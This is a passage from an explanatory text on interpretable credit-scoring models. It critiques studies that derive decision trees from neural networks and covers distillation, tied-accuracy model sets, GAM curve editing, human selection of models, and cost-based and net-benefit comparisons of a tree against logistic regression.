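In the partial dependence plots, the predicted risk of default fell by a third over the first five years in a job, by half over ten years, and to about 10% beyond 30 years. The results were nearly the same across the ten networks. Gadzinski and Castello therefore call the tree's cut-off of five years "bold". The curve for savings, which could be negative on the study's scale, was steeper. Predicted risk was as high as 85% at the lowest savings but under 37.5% once savings were positive, even below the tree's savings cut-off. The tree therefore rejected people whom the networks classed as acceptable. Having a fixed job made little difference to predicted risk on average.

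The researchers made a partial dependence plot for every pair of inputs, setting both inputs at once, and kept the pairs whose highest and lowest predicted risks were at least 20 percentage points apart. Among applicants with five years in the job, those without a past default had half the predicted risk of those with one. A fixed job reduced the predicted risk only for people with positive savings.

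The 20-point rule is a poor test for interactions. Two inputs that each matter a lot will pass it even if neither changes the effect of the other. ALE plots for pairs of inputs subtract each input's separate effect, so they would have isolated the interaction. They would also have been more reliable with correlated inputs, which Gadzinski and Castello suspected in their data but did not measure.

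They used what they describe as a simple algorithm to rank the inputs from the ALE plots. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, have since proposed a formal score for this purpose. They designed it for correlated inputs, where the usual scores either rely on unrealistic cases or understate the inputs' importance. But even a perfect ranking is only a rough guide to the order of questions in a tree, because the third question applies only to applicants with short tenure and no past default, while the plots average over all applicants.

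### The two new trees

Gadzinski and Castello built one new tree by moving savings from the last question to the third and the fixed job from third to last, with every cut-off unchanged. (Their text says that home ownership and job type changed places, but the tree they drew and the number of exits they counted fit savings and job type.) They built another by adding two questions to the reordered tree. Written out as rules, the trees look like this:

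| Applicant | First tree | Reordered tree | Reordered tree with two added questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than five years in the job | Grant | Grant | Grant unless there is a past default |
| Five years or less, past default | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse unless savings are high |
| Five years or less, no past default | Grant if the job is fixed and the applicant also owns a home or has enough savings | Grant if the applicant has a fixed job, a home or enough savings | Same as the reordered tree |

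The last column follows the drawing, which again differs from the text. The text describes a check for past defaults among people with five to ten years in the job and a requirement of positive savings for people with fixed jobs.

Swapping two questions had a large effect. Among applicants with short tenure and no past default, the first tree required a fixed job and something else, while the reordered tree requires only one of three things. It therefore accepts everyone the first tree accepted, and many more.

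### The results

The researchers tested each model on 100 random splits of the data. In their tables, repayment is the positive outcome, so "sensitivity" means the share of repayers accepted and "specificity" means the share of defaulters refused. This is the reverse of the earlier examples.

| Model | Inputs | Accuracy | Repayers accepted | Defaulters refused | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
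| Grant every loan | 0 | 71% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| First tree | 5 | 72.6% | 76.1% | 63.5% | 69.8% |
| Reordered tree | 5 | 76.6% | 92.4% | 36.4% | 64.4% |
| Reordered tree with added questions | 5 | 76.6% | 90.2% | 41.9% | 66.1% |
| XGBoost | 13 | 76.7% | 87.6% | 49.2% | 68.4% |
| Ten neural networks | 5 | 77.1% | 89.6% | 45.7% | 67.7% |
| Logistic regression | 5 | 77.7% | 91.2% | 43.0% | 67.1% |
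| Ten neural networks | 13 | 78.8% | 89.4% | 52.5% | 71.0% |
| Logistic regression | 13 | 79.1% | 91.5% | 47.0% | 69.3% |

Both new trees were four points more accurate than the first tree and almost matched XGBoost. But balanced accuracy, the measure used to select the first tree, fell by 5.4 points after the reordering, and the added questions recovered less than two of those points. In a test sample of 889 loans, the reordered tree would accept about 103 more repayers than the first tree, and about 70 more defaulters. That is a net gain of 33 correct decisions, but a lender that loses far more on a default than on a lost customer would be worse off.

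Part of the change came from a switch of goal. The researchers had first trained the networks with a standard measure of error that does not give the two rates equal weight. When they retrained the networks on a measure that combined the two rates, as the tree's measure did, the plots confirmed the tree's original order. That order therefore suited the tree's goal but not the one the networks were first trained on. But the switch may not explain the whole gain, because when Gadzinski and Castello had the tree-building program maximise accuracy instead, its tree scored 74% on the first test sample, the same as the original tree.

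The comparison also gives little reason to think a black box was necessary. Logistic regression, which is interpretable, was more accurate than the neural networks with both five and 13 inputs. A team that had tried several kinds of simple model would have found it before training any networks. On balanced accuracy, the first tree was an estimated 1.2 points behind the best model, which would be within the lender's two-point margin. But the researchers don't seem to have tuned the other models' cut-offs for balanced accuracy, and doing so might have widened the gap.

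Gadzinski and Castello call the new trees significantly better than the first one, with a p-value of 5.3%, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. Their figure matches a test that treats the results as coming from two separate samples of 889 loans, but both trees classified the same loans. The trees' decisions differ only for the 173 or so extra applicants whom the reordered tree accepts, and a paired test on those cases gives a p-value of about 1%. The gain in accuracy is therefore probably not due to sampling chance.

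The result may still be slightly inflated, because the researchers cited the first tree's results on the test sample as support for the new order, so those loans influenced the design. The 100 later splits do not fix this, because they draw on the same 4,445 loans, and about four-fifths of each new test sample would come from the original training set. The bias from so few changes is probably small. A better test would use new loans, and the researchers' business partner had agreed to try the model on some. A non-disclosure agreement covers the original data, but readers can try the procedure on tidymodels' *credit data*, a public set of 4,454 loans. Twelve of its 13 inputs have the same names as the study's, in the same order.

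The study does show the procedure is practical. Two people turned the behaviour of ten neural networks into trees that fit on a page, and the plots showed specific weaknesses, such as a savings cut-off that was too strict. But the study did not compare the resulting changes with ones the researchers might have made without a black box, for example by reading the weights of the logistic regression. The lender should also train its challenger on the measure in its requirements record, because otherwise the changes based on it may serve some other goal.

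### Distillation and borrowed inputs

*Distillation* transfers what a black box has learned to a simple model without anyone reading plots. The analyst trains the black box, called the teacher, runs it on many cases, and fits the simple model to its predictions instead of the real outcomes. This can help because a real outcome is only a yes or a no and depends partly on luck, while a teacher's prediction of 0.31 estimates how risky an applicant is. The teacher can also label extra cases, including applicants the lender refused in the past, although nobody knows how accurate those labels are.

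A student model also copies its teacher's mistakes, so the analyst should test it on real outcomes as well as on how often it agrees with the teacher. The student's form also limits what it can reproduce. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained decision trees of up to ten levels on 10,000 artificial cases and replaced the outcomes with the trees' predictions. They then tried to recover those predictions with an explainable boosting machine (EBM) and with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables. TabPFN reproduced the trees more faithfully, even though the EBM could use pairs of inputs. A four-question tree fitted to a forest's predictions would lose much more detail than the EBM did.

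Distillation doesn't always produce an interpretable model. For example, TabPFN-2.5 can be distilled into a smaller neural network that runs faster but is as opaque as the original.

A more selective approach is to add individual patterns from the black box to the simple model as new inputs. If many trees in a forest split on savings directly after separating out short tenures, the analyst can add a column for "short tenure and low savings" to a logistic regression. RuleFit, a method from 2008, automates this by extracting rules from an ensemble of trees.

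Credit-scoring companies use the same idea to divide customers into groups, each with its own scorecard. Traditional groups are broad, such as new and existing customers. Zoldi, of the scoring company FICO, recommends using machine learning to find better groups, which improves the predictions without making the scorecards opaque. FICO's *Get the Balance Right* describes an ensemble of trees that was nearly twice as good as a traditional model at predicting car insurance fraud for a Chinese insurer. FICO uses such ensembles for insight and does not deploy them. The fraud result comes from the vendor's own laboratory study and measures the performance of the ensemble, not of any scorecard built with its help.

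### Choosing interactions with a pretrained model

Jia and colleagues use a pretrained model to decide which interactions a GAM should include. An EBM normally chooses its pairs with a method called FAST. Their alternative, TabDistill, works as follows:

1. Give the dataset to TabPFN.
2. For each case, hide different combinations of inputs from TabPFN and record how its prediction changes. A second program uses these changes to identify the few combinations that matter most.
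3. Count how often each combination appears across all the cases.
4. Add the most frequent ones to an EBM, which then learns their effects from the real outcomes.

The last step keeps the final model from simply copying TabPFN. If a combination chosen using TabPFN is useless, the EBM can learn that it has almost no effect, but the reader still has one more plot to look at.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on 35 datasets for predicting a quantity and 44 for predicting a category, all with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten inputs. On each dataset, they ranked nine ways of choosing interactions. The table gives the average ranks of TabDistill and FAST (lower is better).

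| Interactions added | Accuracy: TabDistill, FAST | AUC: TabDistill, FAST | Mean error for quantities: TabDistill, FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45, 3.89 | 2.80, 4.05 | 1.82, 3.56 |
| 4 | 3.00, 4.48 | 3.64, 3.82 | 3.62, 4.18 |
| 6 | 2.59, 4.14 | 4.00, 3.66 | 3.27, 4.68 |
| 8 | 2.59, 4.05 | 3.59, 3.77 | 4.23, 4.91 |

TabDistill consistently leads on accuracy and on predicting quantities. Its lead on AUC is clear with up to three interactions and mostly disappears after that. This makes sense because choosing interactions well matters most when the model can include only a few, as is the case for a lender who wants a readable model.

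Ranks, however, don't show how large a gain is. Seven of the nine methods were versions of TabDistill, so FAST could rank several places lower while being only very slightly worse than all of them. Jia and colleagues report errors for one dataset, the prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars. With ten interactions, TabDistill explained 85.95% of the variation in price and FAST 85.11%, and the mean error fell by less than 1%. A gain of that size would rarely decide whether a team keeps its simple model.

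In another comparison, an EBM with four interactions from TabDistill had an average rank of 2.26 among six models, ahead of XGBoost at 3.30 but behind TabPFN at 1.63. The comparison did not include an EBM with interactions from FAST, so we can't tell how much of the gap TabDistill closed. TabDistill is slow on large datasets. Tests on fewer than 2,000 cases are also weak evidence for a lender with tens of thousands of loans.

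### What a person adds, and what it costs

The Fiat results also show why a person should review the suggestions. One of TabDistill's ten interactions combined the car's model, its age, and the seller's latitude and longitude. An effect of four inputs is hard to show in one plot. A simpler combination, of location and model, has some basis in the data. In the north, sport versions cost less in the east than in the west, while other versions cost more in the east. But these differences are a few hundred dollars, while sport and other versions differ by about $4,000. A car dealer, unlike a program that counts combinations, might know a reason for the regional differences or dismiss them as noise.

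That kind of judgement matters more for a lender. A credit officer may notice that a suggested pattern depends on an input that applicants can easily misstate, or that the pattern is a proxy for ethnicity. She can also write the justification the regulator expects for a pattern taken from a challenger model. FICO makes the related point that experts have to compensate for biases and gaps in the data used to build a model.

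Human judgement is harder to test than an automated procedure. An analyst can measure how well TabDistill works as a whole by rerunning it on each training portion in cross-validation, but she can't have a colleague read fresh plots 100 times and forget the previous ones each time. Gadzinski and Castello's 100 splits tested two particular trees, and other researchers might have drawn different trees from the same plots. People also make clerical errors, and the mismatch between the study's text and its drawings would matter if a bank programmed its system from the text.

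TabDistill's choices also vary with the number of cases used. When Jia and colleagues used 200 cases instead of 500 to choose eight interactions, 82% of TabDistill's choices stayed the same, compared with 55% for FAST and 50% for RuleFit. With 100 cases, TabDistill's figure fell to 60%.

The lender can combine the two approaches by having a program propose a short ranked list of interactions or new questions. Before learning how much accuracy each one adds, its loan officers strike out any that they can't explain to an applicant or apply within two minutes. The analyst tests the rest by cross-validation on the training loans and keeps those that help. She has already used the latest six months of loans for one final test, so she should compare the improved model with the challenger on loans whose outcomes have become known since then.

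## Letting people choose among models of similar accuracy

The lender's officers have struck out the patterns they couldn't explain, and the analyst has tested the rest by cross-validation. She may now have several improved trees with the same score. Here are two invented ones, with their results on 1,000 past loans:

| | Savings tree | Debt tree |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Past default? If yes, refuse. | Past default? If yes, refuse. |
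| Question 2 | At least £2,000 in savings? If yes, grant. | Debt repayments below 30% of income? If yes, grant. |
| Question 3 | More than five years in the job? If yes, grant. If no, refuse. | More than five years in the job? If yes, grant. If no, refuse. |
| Defaulters caught | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Repayers accepted | 684 of 900 | 684 of 900 |
| Balanced accuracy | 73% | 73% |

The applicant described at the start has three years in her job, no past default and almost no savings. If she also has no debts, the savings tree rejects her application and the debt tree approves it.

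The trees disagree on 90 of the 1,000 loans. Each tree refuses 45 that the other approves, and ten borrowers in each group defaulted, so these loans give the lender no reason to prefer either tree. A loan officer might still prefer the tree that uses debts, because the lender can check an applicant's debts with a credit bureau, whereas she can pass the savings question by borrowing £2,000 from a relative for a week.

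### How much tied models can differ

*Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of this kind of disagreement. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of verdicts that would change if the lender replaced its chosen model with another from the tied set. *Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one tied model gives a different verdict from the chosen one. If the lender chooses the savings tree, both are 9%. If a third tied tree differs from the savings tree on 80 loans, including 30 of the original 90, discrepancy stays at 9% but ambiguity rises to 14%, because the verdict for 140 people now depends on which tree the lender picks.

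GAMs of similar accuracy can also have very different curves. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, trained 92 explainable boosting machines to predict bicycle hires, each of which explained at least 83% of the variation. Some left out weekday or wind speed, and some had a temperature curve that could move in only one direction. Some had at most eight steps per curve, and others had up to 256.

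Many datasets allow several models of similar accuracy, but some do not. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduces TreeFARMS, a program that lists every sparse tree within a chosen tolerance of the best. On a dataset of votes in the US Congress, TreeFARMS found only one such tree.

The tolerance also determines which models count as tied. On the COMPAS data about rearrests, a tolerance of 5% of the best tree's penalised error gives 1,365 trees. If the best tree's penalised error were 0.36, another tree in the set could have a penalised error 0.018 higher, a difference of almost two percentage points. The lender's margin is only two points, so it should use a much smaller tolerance, perhaps 0.3 points. Otherwise its officers could unknowingly choose a model that uses up the margin.

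### Choosing from a large set of trees

People can't read 1,365 trees one by one, so *TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that displays them all as a set of rings. The innermost ring shows the first question of each tree, and the rings outside it show the questions that follow. A segment is larger when more trees use that question at that point. The user can click on a segment to see only the trees it represents, or filter the set by accuracy, depth, inputs used and the number of cases at the smallest endpoint. She can also open several trees side by side, bookmark the ones she likes and add a comment explaining why.

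Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an invented data scientist who explores the 1,365 trees. More than half of them start with prior crimes, and none leaves prior crimes out. When she filters out every tree that uses age or sex, 33 remain, and she picks one short enough to memorise. The filter answers a policy question in seconds: leaving out age and sex costs no more accuracy than the tolerance allows. (Other inputs may still stand in for them.)

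The user can't change a tree in TimberTrek, so its accuracy doesn't need recalculating. But the program that lists the trees selects them by their error on the training data. *VAR* (Jin, 2025) plots each tree as a coloured dot so that a developer can compare training and test performance across the whole set. On credit data from FICO and on the COMPAS data, some trees that did well in training did much worse on the test data. The analyst should therefore score any shortlisted tree on loans that were neither used to build the set nor reserved for the final test.

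Woźnica and colleagues' program, ARSA ML, works with packages that train many models automatically. The user chooses a performance measure and a tolerance, and a dashboard shows how many models come within that tolerance of the best, how often they disagree, and the lowest and highest risk predicted for each person. The user can also keep only the models that are close to the best on two measures at once. Most of the models in their tests were ensembles or neural networks, but a lender could load the predictions of its own decision trees.

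### Editing the curves of a GAM

Choosing from a set works only if the set contains a model that people accept. With a GAM, they can also change the part they object to, because each curve is separate. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces GAM Changer, a tool for making these changes. The user selects a stretch of a curve and can drag it up or down, flatten it, join its ends with a straight line, make it only rise or only fall, or remove its effect.

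After each edit, the program recalculates performance for all cases, for the cases in the selected stretch, or for a group such as women. It also shows how the people affected differ from the rest. The user can record a reason for any edit or undo it, and must confirm every edit before saving the model.

A doctor on the team used the program on a model of sepsis in children, trained on data from 26,564 patients. The predicted risk peaked at a body temperature of about 96°F. The doctor knew of no reason why 96°F should be more dangerous than 95°F, and replaced the peak with a straight line. The predicted risk also fell at very low blood pressures, where there were few patients. Only 19 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program had blood pressure more than 20 points below normal. The doctor raised the curve there, preferring false alarms to missed cases.

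The team also edited a model that predicts death from pneumonia. The model gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, so the team raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of 5,000 people and turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms, lowering accuracy by 0.04 percentage points. The program showed that the edit disproportionately affected women.

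The pneumonia model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, probably because hospitals treat pneumonia patients with asthma sooner and more intensively. The team removed this effect, since a hospital using the model to decide whom to admit might have sent those patients home. Past records can't show whether the edit was right, because the asthma patients in them had received the extra care. A lender could face the same problem if it gave struggling customers payment holidays and its model then learned that payment holidays lower the risk of default.

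Both medical sessions used patients from the training data, so the accuracy figures on screen do not measure how the edited models would perform on new patients.

### Using human judgement in the search

People can also influence which models a program looks for. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, measured how quickly people could work out a model's prediction for a given case. A model's score was

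$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\; t_{\max} - \bar{t}(x_n, M)\right),$$

where $\bar{t}(x_n, M)$ is the average time people needed to work out the prediction of model $M$ for case $x_n$, and $t_{\max}$ is a cap. The researchers trained 500 decision trees on each dataset and considered only those above an accuracy threshold. They then tested one tree at a time on a group of machine learning researchers, using the results so far to choose the next tree.

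After ten rounds, response times had fallen on both datasets. The search settled on decision trees with few questions and short paths for data about poisonous mushrooms, and on trees with few different inputs for census data about income. A team that minimises only the number of questions may therefore not get the tree that people find easiest to follow. But the accuracy thresholds were loose. On the mushroom data, the search accepted any tree above 95%, although the best trees classified every mushroom correctly. An earlier trial with paid online workers failed because their response times varied too much.

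In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) had 61 engineering students guide a program that searched for short formulas. During the search, each student saw pairs of candidate formulas and clicked on the one they found more interpretable. A neural network learned the student's preferences from these clicks and steered the search towards formulas that matched them. A run took about ten minutes.

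The students had similar tastes overall, though some pairs differed widely. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings of the formulas and 1 means unrelated rankings, two students' rankings were about 0.13 apart on average, and a student's ranking was about 0.25 from a ranking based on length. Some of this similarity may come from the method, because every student's network had the same initial training.

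Personalising the search sometimes reduced accuracy. For house prices, formulas in the middle of the range from most accurate to simplest had a mean squared error of 28.9, compared with 24.2 when the program minimised only length. There was almost no difference between the most accurate formulas. For house prices, the students preferred the more complex personalised formulas to equally accurate short ones, but for credit they slightly preferred the short ones. They didn't know what the inputs meant, so they could judge only how a formula looked and not whether it made sense, as a loan officer has to.

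### Whether people choose well

Rosenberger and colleagues tested whether people do better with a model chosen for them personally. They recruited 108 people with management experience to play managers of a bicycle-hire company. Everyone looked at several of the 92 GAMs and rated how helpful each was. The program then gave 53 people a model matched to their ratings and the other 55 a random one. Everyone had to write five insights for managers based on their model.

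Personalisation made no significant difference. The insights scored an average of 1.82 out of six points with a personalised model and 1.88 with a random one. The groups also did not differ significantly in how useful or easy they found their models. Most insights simply described the plots, so the task may have been too easy to show a benefit.

Rosenberger and colleagues emphasise that the 53 people ended up with 44 different models, and conclude that people have distinct needs. That number is weak evidence, because 53 people picking at random from 92 models would end up with about 40 different ones. The ratings did at least partly reflect real preferences, since almost everyone disliked models in which only the wind-speed curve was required to only rise or only fall. But the study doesn't show that a lender should give each officer a different model. Doing so would also make an applicant's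 result depend on which officer handled her case.

The evidence from business forecasting is more encouraging. Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018), in *Judgmental selection of forecasting models*, asked almost 700 people, including professional forecasters, to choose among four models for predicting a series such as monthly sales. The models differed in whether they included a trend and a seasonal pattern. The researchers compared people's choices with those of an algorithm that rewards a close fit to past data and penalises complexity.

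People did at least as well as the algorithm, and they avoided the worst model more often. Combining a person's choice with the algorithm's, or combining several people's choices, worked significantly better than relying on one person or the algorithm alone. Petropoulos and colleagues had expected people to reject forecasts that looked unreasonable, which an algorithm that sees only past data can't do.

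A forecaster can look at a line on a graph and judge whether next year's sales are believable, but an officer comparing two trees sees the rules and not their effect on 20,000 applicants. The analyst can make the tasks more alike by showing officers some of the 90 applications on which the trees disagree, with the outcomes hidden. The forecasting result also suggests using people mainly to reject bad models, as the lender did when its officers struck out patterns. Combining choices is harder for the lender because three trees voting on each application form a small ensemble, with up to nine questions to follow.

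All of this evidence comes from experiments, demonstrations or interviews. The TimberTrek examples are hypothetical, and the evaluation of VAR consists of comments from five experts. In 2022, the GAM Changer team planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for use in a large hospital, but that plan is not evidence of how patients fared. The evidence does not include a comparison, in a working bank or hospital, of decisions made with an expert's chosen model and decisions made with another model from the same similarly accurate set.

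### What can go wrong

When many models tie in accuracy, people can easily find one that supports what they already believe. An officer who distrusts people with short tenure can search for a tree that starts with tenure, then cite its accuracy as proof that he was right. Woźnica and colleagues use an earlier term, "x-hacking", for choosing a model because of its explanation. To measure the opportunity for it, they find the input that is among the most important in the largest share of tied models, and subtract that share from one. If that input is among the most important in only 40% of the models, the score is 0.6.

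They compared two automated packages on 28 datasets. The score was usually close to zero for AutoGluon at small tolerances, and much higher for H2O. Some of the difference may arise because they measured importance differently for some of H2O's models. A score of zero is also less reassuring than they suggest, because it means only that the models agree on at least one important input. The models could still disagree about all the others, and a lender could still choose among those.

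Experts also disagree about what is plausible. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try GAM Changer on a loan model. The model's predicted chance of repayment rose as debt payments went from 0% to 3% of income, and fell once they passed 8%. Five of the seven thought the initial rise made sense, because people with no debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five removed it anyway, one because he or she wanted the curve to move in only one direction, and the other to avoid penalizing people for having no debt. A third kept the rise but smoothed it, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first. The same bank could therefore end up with different models, depending on which data scientist edited the original.

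An edit that makes a curve look more sensible doesn't necessarily make its predictions better. The low risk for patients over 100 could have been noise, or people who live that long could be unusually resilient. The doctors changed it because wrongly denying care would be worse than a false alarm, which is a good reason for the edit but not evidence that it made the curve more accurate. One of the data scientists did report that smoothing curves and making them only rise or only fall had improved accuracy in deployment, so some edits may make a curve both more sensible and more accurate.

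### Safeguards for the lender

The lender can get most of the benefit of its officers' knowledge while limiting these risks:

1. **Fix the set first.** The analyst sets the tolerance and lists the tied models before any officer sees them. She records how many there are and how often they disagree.
2. **Keep the final test data closed.** Neither the officers nor the analyst may use the newest loans while choosing or editing.
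3. **Ask several officers separately.** Each one rejects unacceptable models and ranks the rest before they discuss them. If their rankings have little in common, the lender should not present the result as expert consensus.
4. **Require a reason for each choice and edit,** written before the officer sees its effect on accuracy. "Applicants can inflate their savings for a week" is a claim that a colleague can check. "This curve looks wrong" is not.
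5. **Say what each edit is for.** If it removes noise, accuracy on other loans should stay the same or improve. If it corrects for something like payment holidays, accuracy on past loans may fall, and the lender needs separate evidence, such as the results of customers who did not get one.
6. **Check who is affected.** The analyst counts the verdicts that change and looks at whether they fall mainly on one group.
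7. **Compare the choice with a random one.** The analyst also draws a model at random from the tied set and scores both on the newest loans. If the officers' model does no better, their reasons for choosing it have to rest on something other than accuracy, such as inputs that are easier to verify.

The analyst then compares the officers' model with the challenger on the same new loans, and tests the gap against the two-point margin.

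## Deciding whether to accept lower accuracy

The head of lending and the data protection officer must approve any escalation. Counting the errors and pricing them shows what the lender would gain more clearly than a gap of 1.2 points of balanced accuracy. In the lender's first test, on 8,000 loans, the challenger caught 16 more defaulters than the simple model and accepted 29 more people who repaid. At £1,800 for a missed default and £200 for a refused repayer, the challenger would have saved £34,600 on those loans, or about £86,500 a year.

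The challenger made fewer errors of both kinds, so the simple model would have done worse however the two kinds were weighted. The choice is harder when each model is better at avoiding a different kind of error, because it then depends on how serious each kind is.

### Expected cost per case

A model's expected cost is the frequency of each error multiplied by what that error costs. For a loan,

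$$\text{cost per applicant} = d\,(1-s_D)\,c_D + (1-d)\,(1-s_R)\,c_R,$$

where $d$ is the share of applicants who would default, $s_D$ is the share of defaulters the model refuses, $s_R$ is the share of repayers it accepts, $c_D$ is the cost of a default and $c_R$ is the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid.

In the UK loan data of Gadzinski and Castello, 71% of borrowers repaid. Their first tree accepted 76.1% of repayers and refused 63.5% of defaulters. Logistic regression on all 13 inputs accepted 91.5% and refused 47.0%. The costs per applicant are therefore

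$$\text{tree: } 0.106\,c_D + 0.170\,c_R \qquad \text{regression: } 0.154\,c_D + 0.060\,c_R.$$

Per 1,000 applicants, the tree approves 48 fewer who would default than the more accurate model does, and rejects 109 more who would repay. Although it is 6.5 points less accurate, the tree costs less overall if a default costs more than 109/48, or about 2.3, times as much as rejecting an applicant who would repay.

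The table extends the calculation to other policies. Costs are per 1,000 applicants, and one unit is the cost of one refused repayer.

| Policy | Repayers refused | Defaulters accepted | Cost at 1:1 | Cost at 2:1 | Cost at 4:1 | Cost at 6:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant every loan | 0 | 290 | 290 | 580 | 1,160 | 1,740 |
| Logistic regression | 60 | 154 | 214 | 368 | 675 | 983 |
| Ten neural networks, 13 inputs | 75 | 138 | 213 | 351 | 626 | 902 |
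| First tree | 170 | 106 | 276 | 381 | 593 | 805 |
| Refuse every loan | 710 | 0 | 710 | 710 | 710 | 710 |

The tree has the lowest cost of the five only when a default costs between about 3.0 and 5.1 times as much as refusing an applicant who would have repaid. Below that range the neural networks or the regression cost less, and above it the lender would do better to stop lending. The range depends on the default rate. The invented lender has a ratio of 9:1 but no reason to stop lending, because only one in ten of its applicants defaults.

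The comparison is also unfair to the regression. A lender with reliable risk estimates should refuse an applicant when the expected loss from a default exceeds the expected loss from a refusal, which happens at a risk of

$$t = \frac{c_R}{c_R + c_D}.$$

At a cost ratio of 2.3:1, the cut-off should be 30%. The study's regression seems to have used the usual 50%, which is right only if the two errors cost the same. If the scores of defaulters and repayers follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the cut-off until the regression accepts 76.1% of repayers, as the tree does, would make it refuse about 72% of defaulters, compared with the tree's 63.5%. The regression would then cost less than the tree at every cost ratio. The 72% is a rough estimate, but the gap is large enough that the tree's advantage may come entirely from the regression's cut-off. An analyst should compare models only after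 giving each one the best cut-off for the costs in the requirements record.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers make the same comparison with a measure called *net benefit*. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* (2025) traces the formula to a paper that Peirce published in 1884. In the notation of *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (2026), it is

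$$NB(t) = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t},$$

where $TP$ counts the defaulters refused, $FP$ counts the repayers refused, $n$ is the number of applicants and $t$ is the cut-off defined above. If a default costs four times as much as a refused repayer, $t$ is 20% and each refused repayer counts as a quarter of a default. The tree's net benefit is then 0.184 − 0.170/4, or 0.142, and the regression's is 0.121 at its published cut-off. Using the tree is worth as much as preventing 142 defaults per 1,000 applicants without refusing a single repayer. Net benefit equals the saving over granting every loan, divided by the cost of a default, so it ranks models in the same order as expected cost.

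A *decision curve* plots net benefit over a range of $t$, with each model's cut-off moved to match. This makes the loan comparison fair if the predicted risks are accurate. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests reading the vertical axis as "benefit" and the horizontal axis as "preference", and recommending the model with the highest benefit across the range of reasonable preferences.

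The team should choose that range before seeing the curves, for the same reason that it fixes the margin in advance. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* sets its range in advance at cut-offs from 5%, where one missed cancer counts as much as 19 unnecessary referrals, to 30%, where it counts as much as 2.3. A lender with a cost ratio between 6:1 and 12:1 would look at cut-offs between about 8% and 14%.

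A decision curve can be hard to read for someone who doesn't build models. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (2026), which compares a full model with a reduced one, also reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at several cut-offs, which approvers will probably find easier to use. Calculating net benefit can also show that a lead in AUC has less practical value than it suggests. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk models for heart surgery, reports that researchers in that field seldom calculate net benefit. Researchers who did calculate it, using a large national database, judged the advantage of machine learning over the established score to be modest.

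### Faults that a good score can hide

Expected cost and net benefit both depend on past outcomes. If the records of those outcomes are misleading, a model can score well by learning a pattern that would harm people once the model is in use.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A program that learned readable rules was less accurate than the network, but one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death. This pattern, already described in the editing of GAMs, resulted from the intensive care that patients with asthma received.

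The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same thing. They could have fixed this in several ways, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they had no way to find out what else the network had learned. If pregnant women had also received more intensive care, for example, the network might have rated them as low-risk and recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

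Testing on unseen patients could not have exposed the problem, because rating patients with asthma as low-risk made a model more accurate in such tests. Some of the network's nine-point lead may have come from patterns like this one.

But some of the network's advantage in accuracy was probably real, and giving it up could have led to more deaths. Suppose that 11% of patients die, as in the project's second dataset, and that each model wrongly flags 30% of the patients who survive. If the scores follow bell curves, the network would flag about 92 of the 109 patients per 1,000 who die, and the regression about 76. The regression would then send home 16 more people who needed a hospital bed. A reliabilist could fairly object that the researchers accepted this risk to avoid faults that nobody had found, apart from the one involving asthma. Their choice is easier to defend because the network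 was going into a clinical trial with real patients, and because the one fault they found was dangerous.

Later work greatly reduced the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM with ten pairwise interactions to the second dataset, of 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. They did not rerun the neural network, but if it kept its earlier lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression, it would roughly match the GAM. The GAM's curves again showed lower predicted risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason.

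Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on how people will use the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who want to predict what happens to patients under normal care. But it needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide who gets that care.

Finding faults by reading a model can also raise accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team correct the data and some false assumptions about the data, which improved performance significantly. The most accurate models at the end were sparse.

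### Other benefits that error costs omit

**Contestability.** A loan applicant who learns that she was refused because her savings were too low can produce a bank statement that the lender missed. If the lender used a random forest, she can still correct her record, but neither she nor the loan officer can tell in advance which corrections would matter. People who use a model also need to know which factors it leaves out. COMPAS, a score used in US courts, does not include the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many of them don't know it is missing.

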